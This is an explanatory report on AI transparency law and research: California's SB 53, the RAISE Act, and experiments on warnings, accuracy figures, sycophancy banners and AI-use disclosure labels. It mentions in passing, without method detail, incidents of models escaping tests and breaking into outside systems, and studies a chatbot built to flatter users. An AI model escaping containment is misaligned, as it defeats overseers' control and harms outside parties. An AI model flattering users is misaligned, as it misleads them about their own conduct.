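How companies respond depends on which statements create legal risk. American courts usually treat a vague boast, such as "we put safety first", as puffery that no reasonable customer would rely on. They take specific claims more seriously. A company could be sued for saying that its chatbot answered 96% of medication questions safely if the true figure was 80%. Even if the 96% was accurate, the company could be accused of deception by omission if it knew that the chatbot did badly on questions about combinations of drugs.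 Lawyers who want to avoid all these risks will recommend making only the vague claim.

SB 53's good-faith exception protects a company that honestly reports a test result that turns out to be wrong. It gives less protection to promises about the future, because a company that departs from its published framework may be penalised even if it sincerely expected to comply. Requiring specific figures, as nutrition labelling rules do, would give companies less freedom to choose which favourable claims to make.

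### The case for starting with disclosure

Supporters of SB 53 treat it as a first step in governing AI. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because detailed rules cannot keep pace with the technology. A rule written in 2024 about how to confine a model during a hacking test would probably not have accounted for hundreds of agents working together. A company can update its own published rules as fast as its models change, and the law holds it to what it has published.

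Brookings, another think tank, argues that SB 53 turns abstract debates about safety into a duty that regulators and courts can evaluate. Before 2026, a developer could abandon a voluntary safety policy and face only some bad press. A large developer in California now risks a fine of up to $1 million for each violation, and employees who report one have legal protection. The Midas Project's complaint shows that outsiders are reading the frameworks closely enough to base complaints on them. But $1 million is a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million, and the duty to follow its own framework requires little of a company whose framework is weak.

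Supporters also say that early laws should produce evidence for later ones. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for giving the state data on risks as they emerge. Ziosi and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma in which legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too soon, but people may get hurt if they wait. Disclosure is meant to provide evidence in the meantime. These authors know the law well, and some have a stake in it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the expert group behind SB 53, now works for Anthropic, and another member of the writing group has joined the Office of Emergency Services.

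California learned quickly and published recommendations for a stronger law on 18 November 2026, announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under these recommendations, the state would set minimum safety standards instead of leaving them to companies, and would require independent testing throughout a model's development. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident, and the state could order a dangerous model to be shut down in an emergency. SB 53 also makes a modest provision for updates by requiring the Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, according to the National Law Review.

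However, the announcement justifies these proposals by citing dozens of incidents in which models escaped from tests and broke into outside systems. Companies disclosed the best-known incidents voluntarily, although SB 53 did not require it. Officials may have learned more from confidential summaries that nobody else has seen. On the public record, though, SB 53 contributed to the next law mainly by failing to cover an incident that almost everyone thought it should have covered. California was lucky to get this useful evidence, because a company that kept quiet about a similar attack might not have broken any reporting rule.

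| Law | Compliance observed | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | 18 audits and 13 notices from 391 employers in late 2023; at least 17 potential problems at 32 companies that had published audits | How many employers use covered tools, and how many keep bad audits private |
| California AB 2013 | In force since January 2026; xAI is challenging it in court | Whether companies' descriptions of their data are complete |
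| EU training-content summary | Little to judge yet, since many older models have until August 2027 | Whether the listed sources are complete, and how strictly the Commission will enforce the duty |
| California SB 53: frameworks | Companies have published frameworks; OpenAI disputes one alleged breach | Whether staff follow the frameworks, and how courts will read ambiguous promises |
| California SB 53: incident reports | The break-ins of summer 2026 did not trigger the duty | How many incidents companies have reported in confidence, and how many they should have reported |
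| New York RAISE Act | Registration is open; the other duties begin on 1 January 2027 | Whether a shorter deadline matters when the definition of an incident is the same |
| Consumer-protection law | An FTC inquiry and several state suits are under way | Whether companies will respond with better evidence or vaguer claims |

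## Does disclosing an AI system's limits improve trust calibration?

ChatGPT comes with a notice that it can make mistakes. A user who takes the notice seriously will trust the chatbot less, but she may trust its right answers less along with its wrong ones, in which case the notice hasn't helped her decide which answers to act on. Researchers have tested such warnings, and more specific ones, on several thousand people.

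### How researchers measure calibration

The simplest measure of trust calibration is the gap between how often a person thinks a system is right and how often it is right. Suppose the daughter asks the medicines chatbot equal numbers of easy questions, about one common drug, and hard questions, about several drugs at once. The chatbot is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 60% on hard ones. She doesn't know that the number of drugs matters, so she gives every answer an 85% chance of being right. Her trust is 10 points too low on easy questions and 25 points too high on hard ones, an average error of 17.5 points.

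| What she has read | Trust on easy questions (right 95% of the time) | Trust on hard questions (right 60% of the time) | Average error | Average trust minus overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 85% | 17.5 points | +7.5 points |
| "This chatbot can make mistakes" | 65% | 65% | 17.5 points | −12.5 points |
| A milder general warning | 77.5% | 77.5% | 17.5 points | 0 |
| "This chatbot is often wrong about combinations of drugs" | 90% | 65% | 5 points | 0 |

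Better wording would not fix the general warning. As long as she trusts every answer equally, at any level between 60% and 95%, she loses a point of calibration on easy questions for each point she gains on hard ones. The warning about combinations works because it lowers her trust where the chatbot is weak and raises it where the chatbot is strong.

The last column shows how researchers can misjudge calibration if they ask only about trust in the chatbot as a whole. After the milder warning, her trust equals the chatbot's overall accuracy of 77.5%, so she would seem perfectly calibrated, even though her trust is off by 17.5 points on every question.

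Researchers can also measure discrimination, which is whether people trust right answers more than wrong ones. In 100 questions of each kind, the chatbot gives 155 right answers and 45 wrong ones. After a general warning, she trusts both equally. After the warning about combinations, her trust averages about 80% on right answers and 68% on wrong ones, because she now doubts the kind of answer that is more often wrong, even though she still can't spot individual mistakes.

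Neither measure shows what people do. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured reliance by asking people to answer a question, showing them a chatbot's advice and letting them answer again. They counted only the cases where the advice differed from the first answer, because a person who already agrees with the chatbot has no decision to make. They then calculated

- the share of good advice that people followed
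- the share of bad advice that people rejected
- the share of good advice followed divided by the share of bad advice followed.

A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often, so they do no better than chance at telling them apart. Suppose the daughter disagrees with the chatbot 100 times, and the chatbot is right in 60 of them. She follows 45 of the 60 good answers (75%) and 20 of the 40 bad ones (50%), a ratio of 1.5. A general warning then makes her more cautious, and she follows 36 good answers (60%) and 16 bad ones (40%). She has avoided four mistakes but rejected nine more good answers, and the ratio is still 1.5. A company could truthfully say that its warning had cut reliance on wrong answers by a fifth.

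*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds a useful baseline, the score a person would get by always following the AI or always ignoring it, whichever is better. People who score below it would have done better to use that fixed rule than to decide case by case whether to follow the AI.

### Warnings about everything

Bo and colleagues tested three ways of making people more careful with a chatbot's advice. The 400 American participants answered two logic questions from a law-school admission test and guessed the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. One group saw a fixed reminder to verify the advice, another saw highlights on words the chatbot was uncertain about, and a third got advice that implied the answer without stating it.

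Of the three, only the plain reminder improved the ratio of good to bad advice followed, and it did so on the logic questions but not on the jars. People mostly relied less on the chatbot, whether it was right or wrong. In some conditions, their confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or ignored its advice than after they had made the right choice.

The reminder's success on the logic questions supports using disclaimers, but the reminder made no significant difference to how many questions people got right. Across all the groups, people answered 36% of the logic questions correctly by themselves and 46% with the chatbot's help. They would have reached 62% if they had chosen the right answer whenever either their own or the chatbot's was right. Bo and colleagues also expect a fixed reminder to lose its effect as users learn to ignore it.

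Other general warnings have done no better. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people handle AI errors and found the weakest and most mixed results for general warnings, which are among the easiest for companies to add. In one trial, medical students who saw the standard "ChatGPT can make mistakes" notice took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice as often as those who didn't. In another experiment, a warning about AI as a source made people trust AI less in general, but false claims written by AI still influenced them just as much.

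Companies may value such warnings as legal protection, but Blanchard and colleagues think the protection is limited. They cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

### A chatbot that always takes your side

A general warning ought to work better when a chatbot has the same fault in every answer, because users then don't need to tell good answers from bad. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested a case like this. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives, such as leaving someone out, with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Each conversation lasted eight turns.

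A quarter of the participants saw no label. The others saw one of three banners, which stayed above the chat throughout the conversation. The simplest banner read, "This chatbot is AI, not human." The second warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. The third and strongest added that such agreement had been shown to damage people's relationships and well-being.

The table gives the effect of each banner in standard deviations, compared with no label. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

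| Outcome | Plain AI notice | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | No detectable effect | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | No detectable effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that it is objective | No detectable effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No detectable effect | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
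| Willingness to repair the conflict | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The plain notice, which is close to what Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires of chatbots, had no measurable effect. Participants probably already knew that they were talking to an AI. The warnings about flattery lowered trust only slightly. An effect of 0.18 means that about 57% of the people who saw no label trusted the chatbot more than the average person who saw the warning.

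This lower trust was more warranted, since the chatbot would have defended almost anything its users had done. But the banners barely changed how convinced users were that they were in the right, and didn't make them more willing to apologise or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood and cared for, a feeling that none of the banners reduced. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters its users without thinking that it is flattering them personally.

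The warnings may still have a small benefit. The researchers decided in advance that an effect below 0.15 would be too small to matter, but the intervals for both flattery warnings extend slightly beyond 0.15 for people's belief that they were in the right. The experiment also had no group with a chatbot that disagreed with people, so it can't show how much of the flattery's influence the warnings could have removed. Earlier experiments found that flattering chatbots make people less willing to repair a conflict.

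This is a reason not to judge the medicines chatbot's disclosure by surveys of trust. If the daughter has doubled her father's dose and the chatbot tells her this was sensible, the banner could make her rate the chatbot as less trustworthy, but she could still give him the doubled dose again tomorrow.

### Saying where the mistakes are

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) ran an experiment much like the worked example about easy and hard questions. Their 225 participants sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake, labelled satellite images or identified birds. Some worked alone, and others had advice from an AI that the researchers described as 90% accurate. The researchers set the AI to be right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but only 3 of 10 difficult ones, such as very short reviews or two similar species of woodpecker. Some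 of those with advice also saw a note beside each difficult item giving the AI's accuracy on that type of item.

On the reviews and the birds, people who had both the AI and the notes were more accurate than people working alone. They were not more accurate on the satellite images, where people working alone were already right about 90% of the time. However, people with the notes were not significantly more accurate overall than people who had the AI without them. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from the notes.

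The best evidence that the notes help comes from the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answer did worse on them than people with no AI, because they accepted its mistakes. Adding the notes removed this harm. The notes made no difference on the difficult reviews. Participants who learned that the AI was probably wrong still had to judge for themselves whether the reviewer had really stayed at a Chicago hotel, and most people are bad at that. However, since a review can only be genuine or fake, they could have reversed the advice of a tool that is right only 20% of the time.

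A warning about hard cases is therefore most useful to someone who has another way to get the answer. The daughter can ask the pharmacist about combinations of drugs. Someone who uses the chatbot at midnight because no pharmacy is open would learn that the answer is doubtful but not what to do instead.

Cabrera and colleagues' notes changed some behaviour but not how much people said they trusted the AI or how helpful they found it. Ibrahim and colleagues' warnings changed trust but barely changed behaviour. A government that measured its labelling law by asking people how much they trust AI could therefore overestimate or underestimate the law's effect on behaviour.

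Developers can also give people something to check, such as links to sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a chatbot. Blanchard and colleagues report that explanations made people rely more on the chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong, while links to sources were associated with less reliance on wrong answers. An explanation can make a wrong answer seem complete, but a reader can open a source and find that it does not support the answer. This is O'Neill's distinction between receiving information and being able to check it.

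Another approach is to make the chatbot's wording reflect its confidence. Blanchard and colleagues describe experiments by Mark Steyvers and others in which people judged a model's accuracy better when its explanations expressed doubt about answers it was likely to get wrong. A system card can't show confidence in individual answers because the company writes it before anyone asks a question.

### Moles and their introductions

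The experiment closest to a system card's limitations section concerned skin cancer. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 418 people in the United Kingdom, who each saw 15 skin lesions that an AI had assessed. Each lesion came with a melanoma score, a score for the prediction's reliability, and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction. Participants then rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy from 0 to 100. The 10% who best estimated the AI's accuracy earned a £1.50 bonus.

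Beforehand, the researchers gave each person one of five introductions to the system:

- no examples
- two examples of confident predictions
- two examples of unconfident predictions
- one example of each
- one example of each, plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction, although the lesion was the same.

People who saw the demonstration of limits trusted the predictions more than people who saw no examples (about 73% versus 67%), and their estimates of accuracy were also about six points higher. This is odd, because the demonstration showed that a little blurring could change the cancer detector's prediction. The experiment doesn't show why trust rose, but the demonstration may have made the system's makers look candid or made people feel that they understood the system.

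Whether this improved their trust calibration depends on how accurate the predictions were. Ventura and colleagues compared people's ratings with six benchmarks, including the accuracy stated in the introduction and the accuracy of the 15 cases each person saw. Calibration differed significantly between the limits group and the group without examples on three of the six benchmarks for trust and on four for estimated accuracy. A general questionnaire about trust in the system showed no reliable difference.

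The researchers consider their prediction that exposing limits would produce the best calibration "partly confirmed", which is generous. They call the differences inconsistent and report the direction of each one only in a supplement. The limits group had also seen two examples, and its trust did not differ significantly from that of people who saw the same kinds of example without the demonstration of limits. The effect could therefore come from the limits, the examples or having more to read.

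The set of 15 cases each person saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust was calibrated, and about 33% for their estimates of accuracy. The introductions added only about 3% to each. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience matters more than what people are told. They are probably right, but these figures exaggerate the difference because most of the benchmarks depended on the cases. If everyone had trusted every prediction at 70% without looking at it, people would have seemed perfectly calibrated if 70% of their predictions were correct, and far too trusting if only 50% were. The cases explained 6.4% of the variation in trust itself, and the introductions added nearly as much, 5.4%.

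Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases either, but participants never learned which predictions were correct, so they had no way to learn how far to trust the software. Doctors who later see a biopsy result can learn this from experience.

### Accuracy figures on the label

Legislators could require companies to state how accurate their systems are. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), participants had to spot fake hotel reviews with a computer's help. They trusted the computer more when they saw a statement of its accuracy, even when the stated accuracy was 50%, which is no better than guessing. The extra trust almost disappeared when the figure was also explained as a frequency, which suggests that people had taken the presence of a number as a good sign without thinking about its size. But *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020)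 reported that guidelines and an accuracy statement did not significantly raise trust in a similar task, so the effect may depend on how the accuracy is presented.

In 2019 Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach compared how an AI system's stated accuracy and its observed accuracy affect people's trust. Both mattered, and the effect of the stated figure depended on what people then observed. According to Ventura and colleagues, later experiments have often found that observed accuracy matters more, although early impressions can also persist.

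This seems to hold outside the laboratory. *Missing Pieces* (2024) followed gig drivers who used a decision aid at work over a longer period. Drivers relied on its estimates more when they thought these had been accurate, even after the researchers controlled for trust. Different ways of showing uncertainty had no uniform effect. Drivers find out at the end of a shift whether an estimate was right, but the daughter usually doesn't, because a slightly wrong dose may cause no symptoms, or symptoms that she blames on her father's age. She therefore needs a published figure more than the drivers do, but is less likely to notice if it is wrong.

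An accurate performance figure may still mislead people about how much a system will help them. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which 1,298 members of the public used chatbots to diagnose a patient in a written scenario. Working alone, the chatbots identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using whatever they normally would. A company could truthfully report the 94.9% in its system card and lead readers to expect far more help than they would get. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) similarly asks what a score of 85% on a standard benchmark would mean to an everyday user, and recommends simple summaries of how a system is likely to perform.

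Adding more true information can make people's judgement worse. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted every Black man would fail the American bar exam and everyone else would pass. They showed its predictions for eight candidates to 83 people. One group saw little more than the candidate's profile, the prediction and the name of the prestigious university where the model's developers worked. Another also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's grades and profiles of similar candidates.

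In one study, three groups saw different amounts of information about a model that predicted who would pass. The information was all correct, but almost none of it helped people see how the model worked. For example, the model's accuracy was 93.7%, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time. People who saw the most information agreed with the model in 82.6% of cases, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups, and they trusted it more than those who saw the least. Of the 28 people who saw the least, 12 noticed a possible problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups.

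The experiment is small, and Correll and colleagues deliberately chose an extreme model and the least helpful facts. But the same problem could arise without any developer intending it, since a long system card also contains many accurate charts that are irrelevant to drug doses.

### Lessons and labels

If warnings do little, schools could teach people how AI systems fail. In 2025 Puppart and Aru found that a short lesson in AI literacy did not reduce people's over-reliance on wrong recommendations from ChatGPT. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how students managed their use of a chatbot in a science task, though that doesn't necessarily mean they judged its answers better. The results might differ because of the lessons, the tasks or what the researchers measured, but two studies are too few to tell.

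Governments could instead require a simple rating, like the coloured energy label on a fridge. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed 16 people prototype labels that graded two image-recognition models on accuracy, speed, energy use and robustness. Most of the interviewees had trained models or used AI at work, and several thought a label would help managers and customers choose.

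Interviewees also misread the labels. "Robustness" meant resistance to deliberately altered images, but one interviewee thought it meant that the model rarely hallucinated. Some did not notice at first that the colours carried information, and one asked, "what does it mean for me when it is green?" Most interviewees were technical people, so the public would presumably do worse. The labels also drew attention to what they graded. Interviewees cared more about energy use after seeing it graded, and a label without a safety grade might make buyers think less about safety.

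Interviewees disagreed about who should award the grades. Many wanted an official, independent body, while nearly half worried that such a body might be biased, open to bribes or easy to trick. Others preferred to run the rating software themselves and check the result. Fischer and colleagues cite one experiment that found a certification seal for AI increased trust and another that found no evidence of this.

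### No one has tested the real documents

No published experiment appears to have measured whether reading a real model card or system card brings people's trust closer to a model's performance. Researchers have studied whether cards affect downloads and what analysts say while reading them. Fischer and colleagues showed their interviewees a real card from Hugging Face, but only to ask how it compared with the labels. In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), people who used a short card on an AI system's risks and benefits worked faster and did better than people who used a full report, although some found the card too simple for complex decisions. Doing better at tasks such as writing an email about a system's risks doesn't show that people know when to believe the system.

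The existing experiments are therefore most relevant to short notices that companies show directly to users. They give good reason to doubt the European Commission's hope that labelling will improve calibration, at least for labels stating only that a chatbot is an AI or can make mistakes. They provide little evidence about safety frameworks or incident reports, which ordinary users hardly ever see.

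Studies with paid participants could overstate or understate how well disclosure works for real users. Participants have to look at the screen where the warning appears, while most people skip such warnings at home. But participants also have little to lose. Bo and colleagues paid them $1.28 plus a bonus of up to 26 cents for about ten minutes' work, and the daughter has much stronger reasons to think before she accepts an answer. The advice was also wrong far more often than users would expect from a good chatbot, including half the time on the logic questions. Someone whose chatbot has been right 50 times in a row may stop looking for mistakes.

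Most of these experiments also lasted less than an hour, which is too short for people to tire of a warning or learn from their mistakes. They rarely involved experts. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) found only three user experiments outside automated driving with expert participants. A hospital committee might make much better use of a list of limits than the paid participants who rated moles.

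Finally, nearly every participant used a single system. A disclosure law could work mainly by helping people choose a better chatbot, even if they remained poor judges of its individual answers. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) describes study designs in which people use several systems whose quality only the researchers know. To test a law, researchers could give people the real system cards for a good and a bad chatbot that answer questions about medicines, and see which they choose. They could also give the cards to pharmacists, who might choose the better chatbot more often and could recommend it to customers who would never read a card.

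## Why does disclosing the use of AI lower trust?

Suppose the pharmacist gives the daughter a leaflet about her father's tablets, with a note at the bottom that AI helped write it. She may trust both the leaflet and the pharmacist less, although he has been right for years and has just been honest with her.

*The transparency dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. Participants consistently placed less trust in people and organisations that disclosed using AI. According to Ober's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (2025), students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

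Trust still fell when people softened the disclosure by saying that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the output. It also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so a legal duty to disclose does not protect those who comply from this loss of trust.

Participants lost more trust in people whom someone else exposed as AI users than in people who disclosed their AI use themselves. Disclosing is therefore the better policy only for people who expect to be exposed.

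### What people hold against AI users

Schilke and Reimann attribute the lower trust to reduced legitimacy, the belief that someone is behaving properly for the setting. People expect a human to do certain kinds of work, and disclosure draws attention to the machine's part in it.

In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Some saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading symbol. Those who saw the disclosure trusted him less, by 0.46 standard deviations, so about 68% of the people who saw no disclosure trusted him more than the average person who saw one.

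The disclosure also made the director's way of working seem less typical, and the director himself less committed to his job and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann think each reaction leads to the next, as people notice something unusual and then start to wonder whether he cares. The experiment shows that disclosure lowered all the ratings, but not that a drop in one caused a drop in the next.

The reason an outlet gives for using AI also affects how people react. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study of AI-generated news images in which people reacted better if the outlet said it had used AI to protect someone's privacy than if it said it wanted to save money. In both cases, they trusted the outlet less than if it had used a photograph.

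### A mistake or a fair inference?

The penalty looks like a mistake if the work is just as good. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an experiment in which 565 people gave identical paintings lower ratings for beauty and meaning when told AI had made them. In another experiment it cites, readers preferred news articles they believed a person had written, even where the computer-written ones had seemed more credible to readers who didn't know the source.

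But people may be judging the author as well as the work. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a study in which disclosing AI use did not change how much readers trusted the quality of a text, but made its creator seem less qualified and less hard-working. This could be a sensible conclusion. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, point out that good prose was some evidence of competence when it took education and effort to write, but AI now produces it with little effort. So the daughter can no longer take a clear leaflet as a sign that the pharmacist has thought about it, or even read it.

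The warehouse experiment measured trust partly by asking participants whether they would give the director an important task without being able to monitor him. A director who has ChatGPT write a dismissal letter might cut corners elsewhere, however good the letter is.

Disclosing the use of AI lowered trust even when the disclosure promised human review. This seems to support the view that the loss of trust is a mistake, but readers have some reason to discount such a promise, because it is easy to write and hard to check.

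To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to measure the quality of the work as well as readers' reactions. Suppose 400 pharmacists each write a leaflet, and a random half of them use AI. Readers see truthful labels and expect serious errors in 5% of the unaided leaflets and 15% of the AI-assisted ones. Specialists then check every leaflet without knowing who used AI. Readers' lower trust in the AI-assisted leaflets is warranted if the specialists find the same error rates, but mistaken if they find serious errors in 5% of both groups.

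A second set of pharmacists should choose whether to use AI, because the choice may reveal something about the person. AI might do no harm when the average pharmacist uses it but appeal mostly to careless ones, in which case readers would be right to be warier of those who chose it. Experiments with invented characters cannot settle this, because the characters have no actual reliability to measure.

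### How much detail should a newspaper give?

The University of Virginia's Darden School of Business describes two 2022 experiments with more than 4,000 people. Labelling a news story "AI-generated" lowered trust in it by 7 to 14 percentage points, whether the story was true or false. Like a general warning that a chatbot makes mistakes, the label made people more doubtful without helping them tell true from false.

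One explanation is that readers assume a machine wrote the whole story without supervision, in which case more detail might reassure them. Prajod, Cools and colleagues tested this in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), using articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. All 34 participants first read articles without a notice about AI use. Then 16 read articles with a one-line notice, and the other 18 read articles with a paragraph that described what the AI had done, stated that a human had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors.

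| Outcome | No notice | One line | Detailed notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Chose to see the article's source | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The detailed notice significantly lowered trust in lifestyle articles. It also reduced subscriptions, though the drop was statistically significant only when AI had written most of the article. Yet 22 of the 34 participants said they preferred the detailed notice.

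Prajod and colleagues suggest that news organisations could favour short notices. This is good advice for keeping readers' trust, but not necessarily for helping them judge when trust is warranted. The short notice on lightly edited articles mentioned only "an extra layer to the editing process", while the long one listed structuring, language and suggestions for fact-checking. The short notice may have reduced trust less because readers could not tell from it how much the AI had done. The researchers also excluded six people who missed or skipped a notice, although everyone had been told to read it.

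In interviews, participants more often said they had looked at a source because the topic interested them than for reasons related to trust. The rise in source-checking may therefore not be the active inquiry that O'Neill recommends, though it resembles it.

### What people conclude from a missing label

Labels on some items also change how people judge unlabelled items. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed this with fact-checkers' warnings. In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans judged 24 headlines, half of them false. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". The warnings made those headlines a little less believable but made all the others more believable, including the false ones without a warning.

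Fact-checkers may have approved a headline that has no warning, or they may never have seen it. Because the first is possible, it is reasonable to believe the headline slightly more. In a second experiment, on which headlines people would share, Pennycook and colleagues also marked some true headlines as "TRUE". The effect disappeared and even reversed slightly, because it was now clear that nobody had checked the unmarked headlines.

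AI labels can have a similar effect, although they concern an image's origin and not its truth. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge news posts with pictures, and showed only some of them "AI-Generated" labels. The labels helped people reject false claims illustrated with AI images. People judged these claims correctly 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without. But people who saw labels also doubted more of the true claims that came with AI images, and believed more of the false claims that came with ordinary photographs.

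Overall, the labels made people very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, and the difference was only just statistically significant. The true claims with AI images were somewhat artificial, because the researchers had made them by rewriting the captions of false posts. An earlier study of AI labels on headlines found no increase in belief in unlabelled headlines, so the effect may be specific to images.

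Incomplete labelling makes the problem worse. In a hypothetical feed of 1,000 images, 500 are honest photographs and 500 are AI-generated, including 100 fakes meant to deceive. Honest users label the other 400 AI images, but the forgers leave their fakes unlabelled.

| | All images, before labelling | Labelled images | Unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |
| Made with AI | 50% | 100% | 17% |
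| Meant to deceive | 10% | 0% | 17% |

Once labelling begins, an unlabelled image is less likely to come from AI than an image was before. But it is more likely to be a deliberate fake, because the harmless AI images are no longer in the unlabelled group. A viewer who treats the label as a warning will doubt 400 harmless images and be less wary of the group that contains every fake.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend teaching people that the label is only about origin. That may not be enough, because the implied truth effect can persist even after researchers explain the labelling policy, as Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) note in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*. Another remedy is to mark genuine material, as Pennycook and colleagues did with true headlines. YouTube already displays "Captured with a camera" on some videos whose embedded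 data confirm it.

### Showing evidence instead of origin

Zhang and colleagues compared a "Made with AI" banner with a panel showing how many of a text's claims had been verified and which sources were used. Their 81 participants each read three short texts, on silk, matcha tea and quantum computing, and rated them from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some texts were true, and others were fluent but made up.

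| What readers saw | Average rating of true texts | Average rating of false texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 5.78 | 6.28 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 6.70 | 5.04 | +1.66 |
| Panel of verified claims | 8.08 | 3.93 | +4.15 |

The banner's result is odd because the same banner appeared on true and false texts, so it gave no clue to which were true. The banner may have made people read more carefully, but the topics could also explain the difference. The true text without a label was always about quantum computing, while the true texts with a banner were about silk or matcha.

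The panel did much better, partly because the researchers had set it to be right every time, so readers could succeed just by believing it. Zhang and colleagues also built a program to produce such scores automatically and tested it on 200 AI answers. Given one accurate answer and one false one, it would score the accurate one higher about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The experiment shows that people can use good evidence about a text's claims, but a company that displayed this program's scores today would mislead readers.

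### Honest users pay and evaders gain

The trust penalty gives people a reason to hide their use of AI. Suppose a designer would lose 20 points of her clients' trust by disclosing it and 30 if somebody exposed her. She would lose less on average by staying silent as long as the chance of exposure was below two-thirds (20 ÷ 30). If exposure also brought a fine as bad for her as losing another 50 points, that threshold would fall to a quarter (20 ÷ 80).

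Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, build a fuller model of this choice for platforms such as YouTube. In their model, viewers discount content with an AI label and detection is imperfect, so some creators hide their use of AI. Compulsory disclosure leaves creators as a group worse off, even when it is the platform's most profitable policy. As AI improves, the platform earns most by relaxing enforcement and eventually abandoning it. But a rule that reduces the platform's profit could still be good for viewers.

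Stricter detection can also harm people who never used AI. Zhang and colleagues note that some detectors often mistake the writing of non-native speakers for AI text, so these writers could suffer the heaviest penalty, the one for being exposed as AI users.

*AI and the research assistant* (2026) found 1,167 disclosures of AI use in 16,300 economics working papers, or about 7%. Nobody knows how many of the other authors used AI. Solo authors disclosed more often than teams, although fear for their reputation should make them more reluctant, because they have no co-author to share the blame. But the disclosures came from so few sources that this pattern may reflect local habits.

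Researchers interviewed for *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) often described disclosure as an "honour" system, since nobody verifies it. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) argues that authors have the most reason to under-report AI use in their most important work, and that vague terms such as "minimal editorial support" let them do so while following the rules. AI developers have reason to use the same defensive wording in their safety frameworks.

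The EU and California distribute these burdens differently. If publishers use the EU's exemption for human-reviewed AI text whenever they can, a label will mean that nobody checked the article, and readers will be right to trust it less. But outsiders can hardly verify that a review took place, so a careless publisher may claim one to avoid the label.

Under California's system of hidden labels, honest users lose no trust among viewers who never look for the label. Forgers cannot simply leave it out, because the AI tool adds it automatically, but they may be able to remove it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out that taking a screenshot removes one widely used kind of embedded data.

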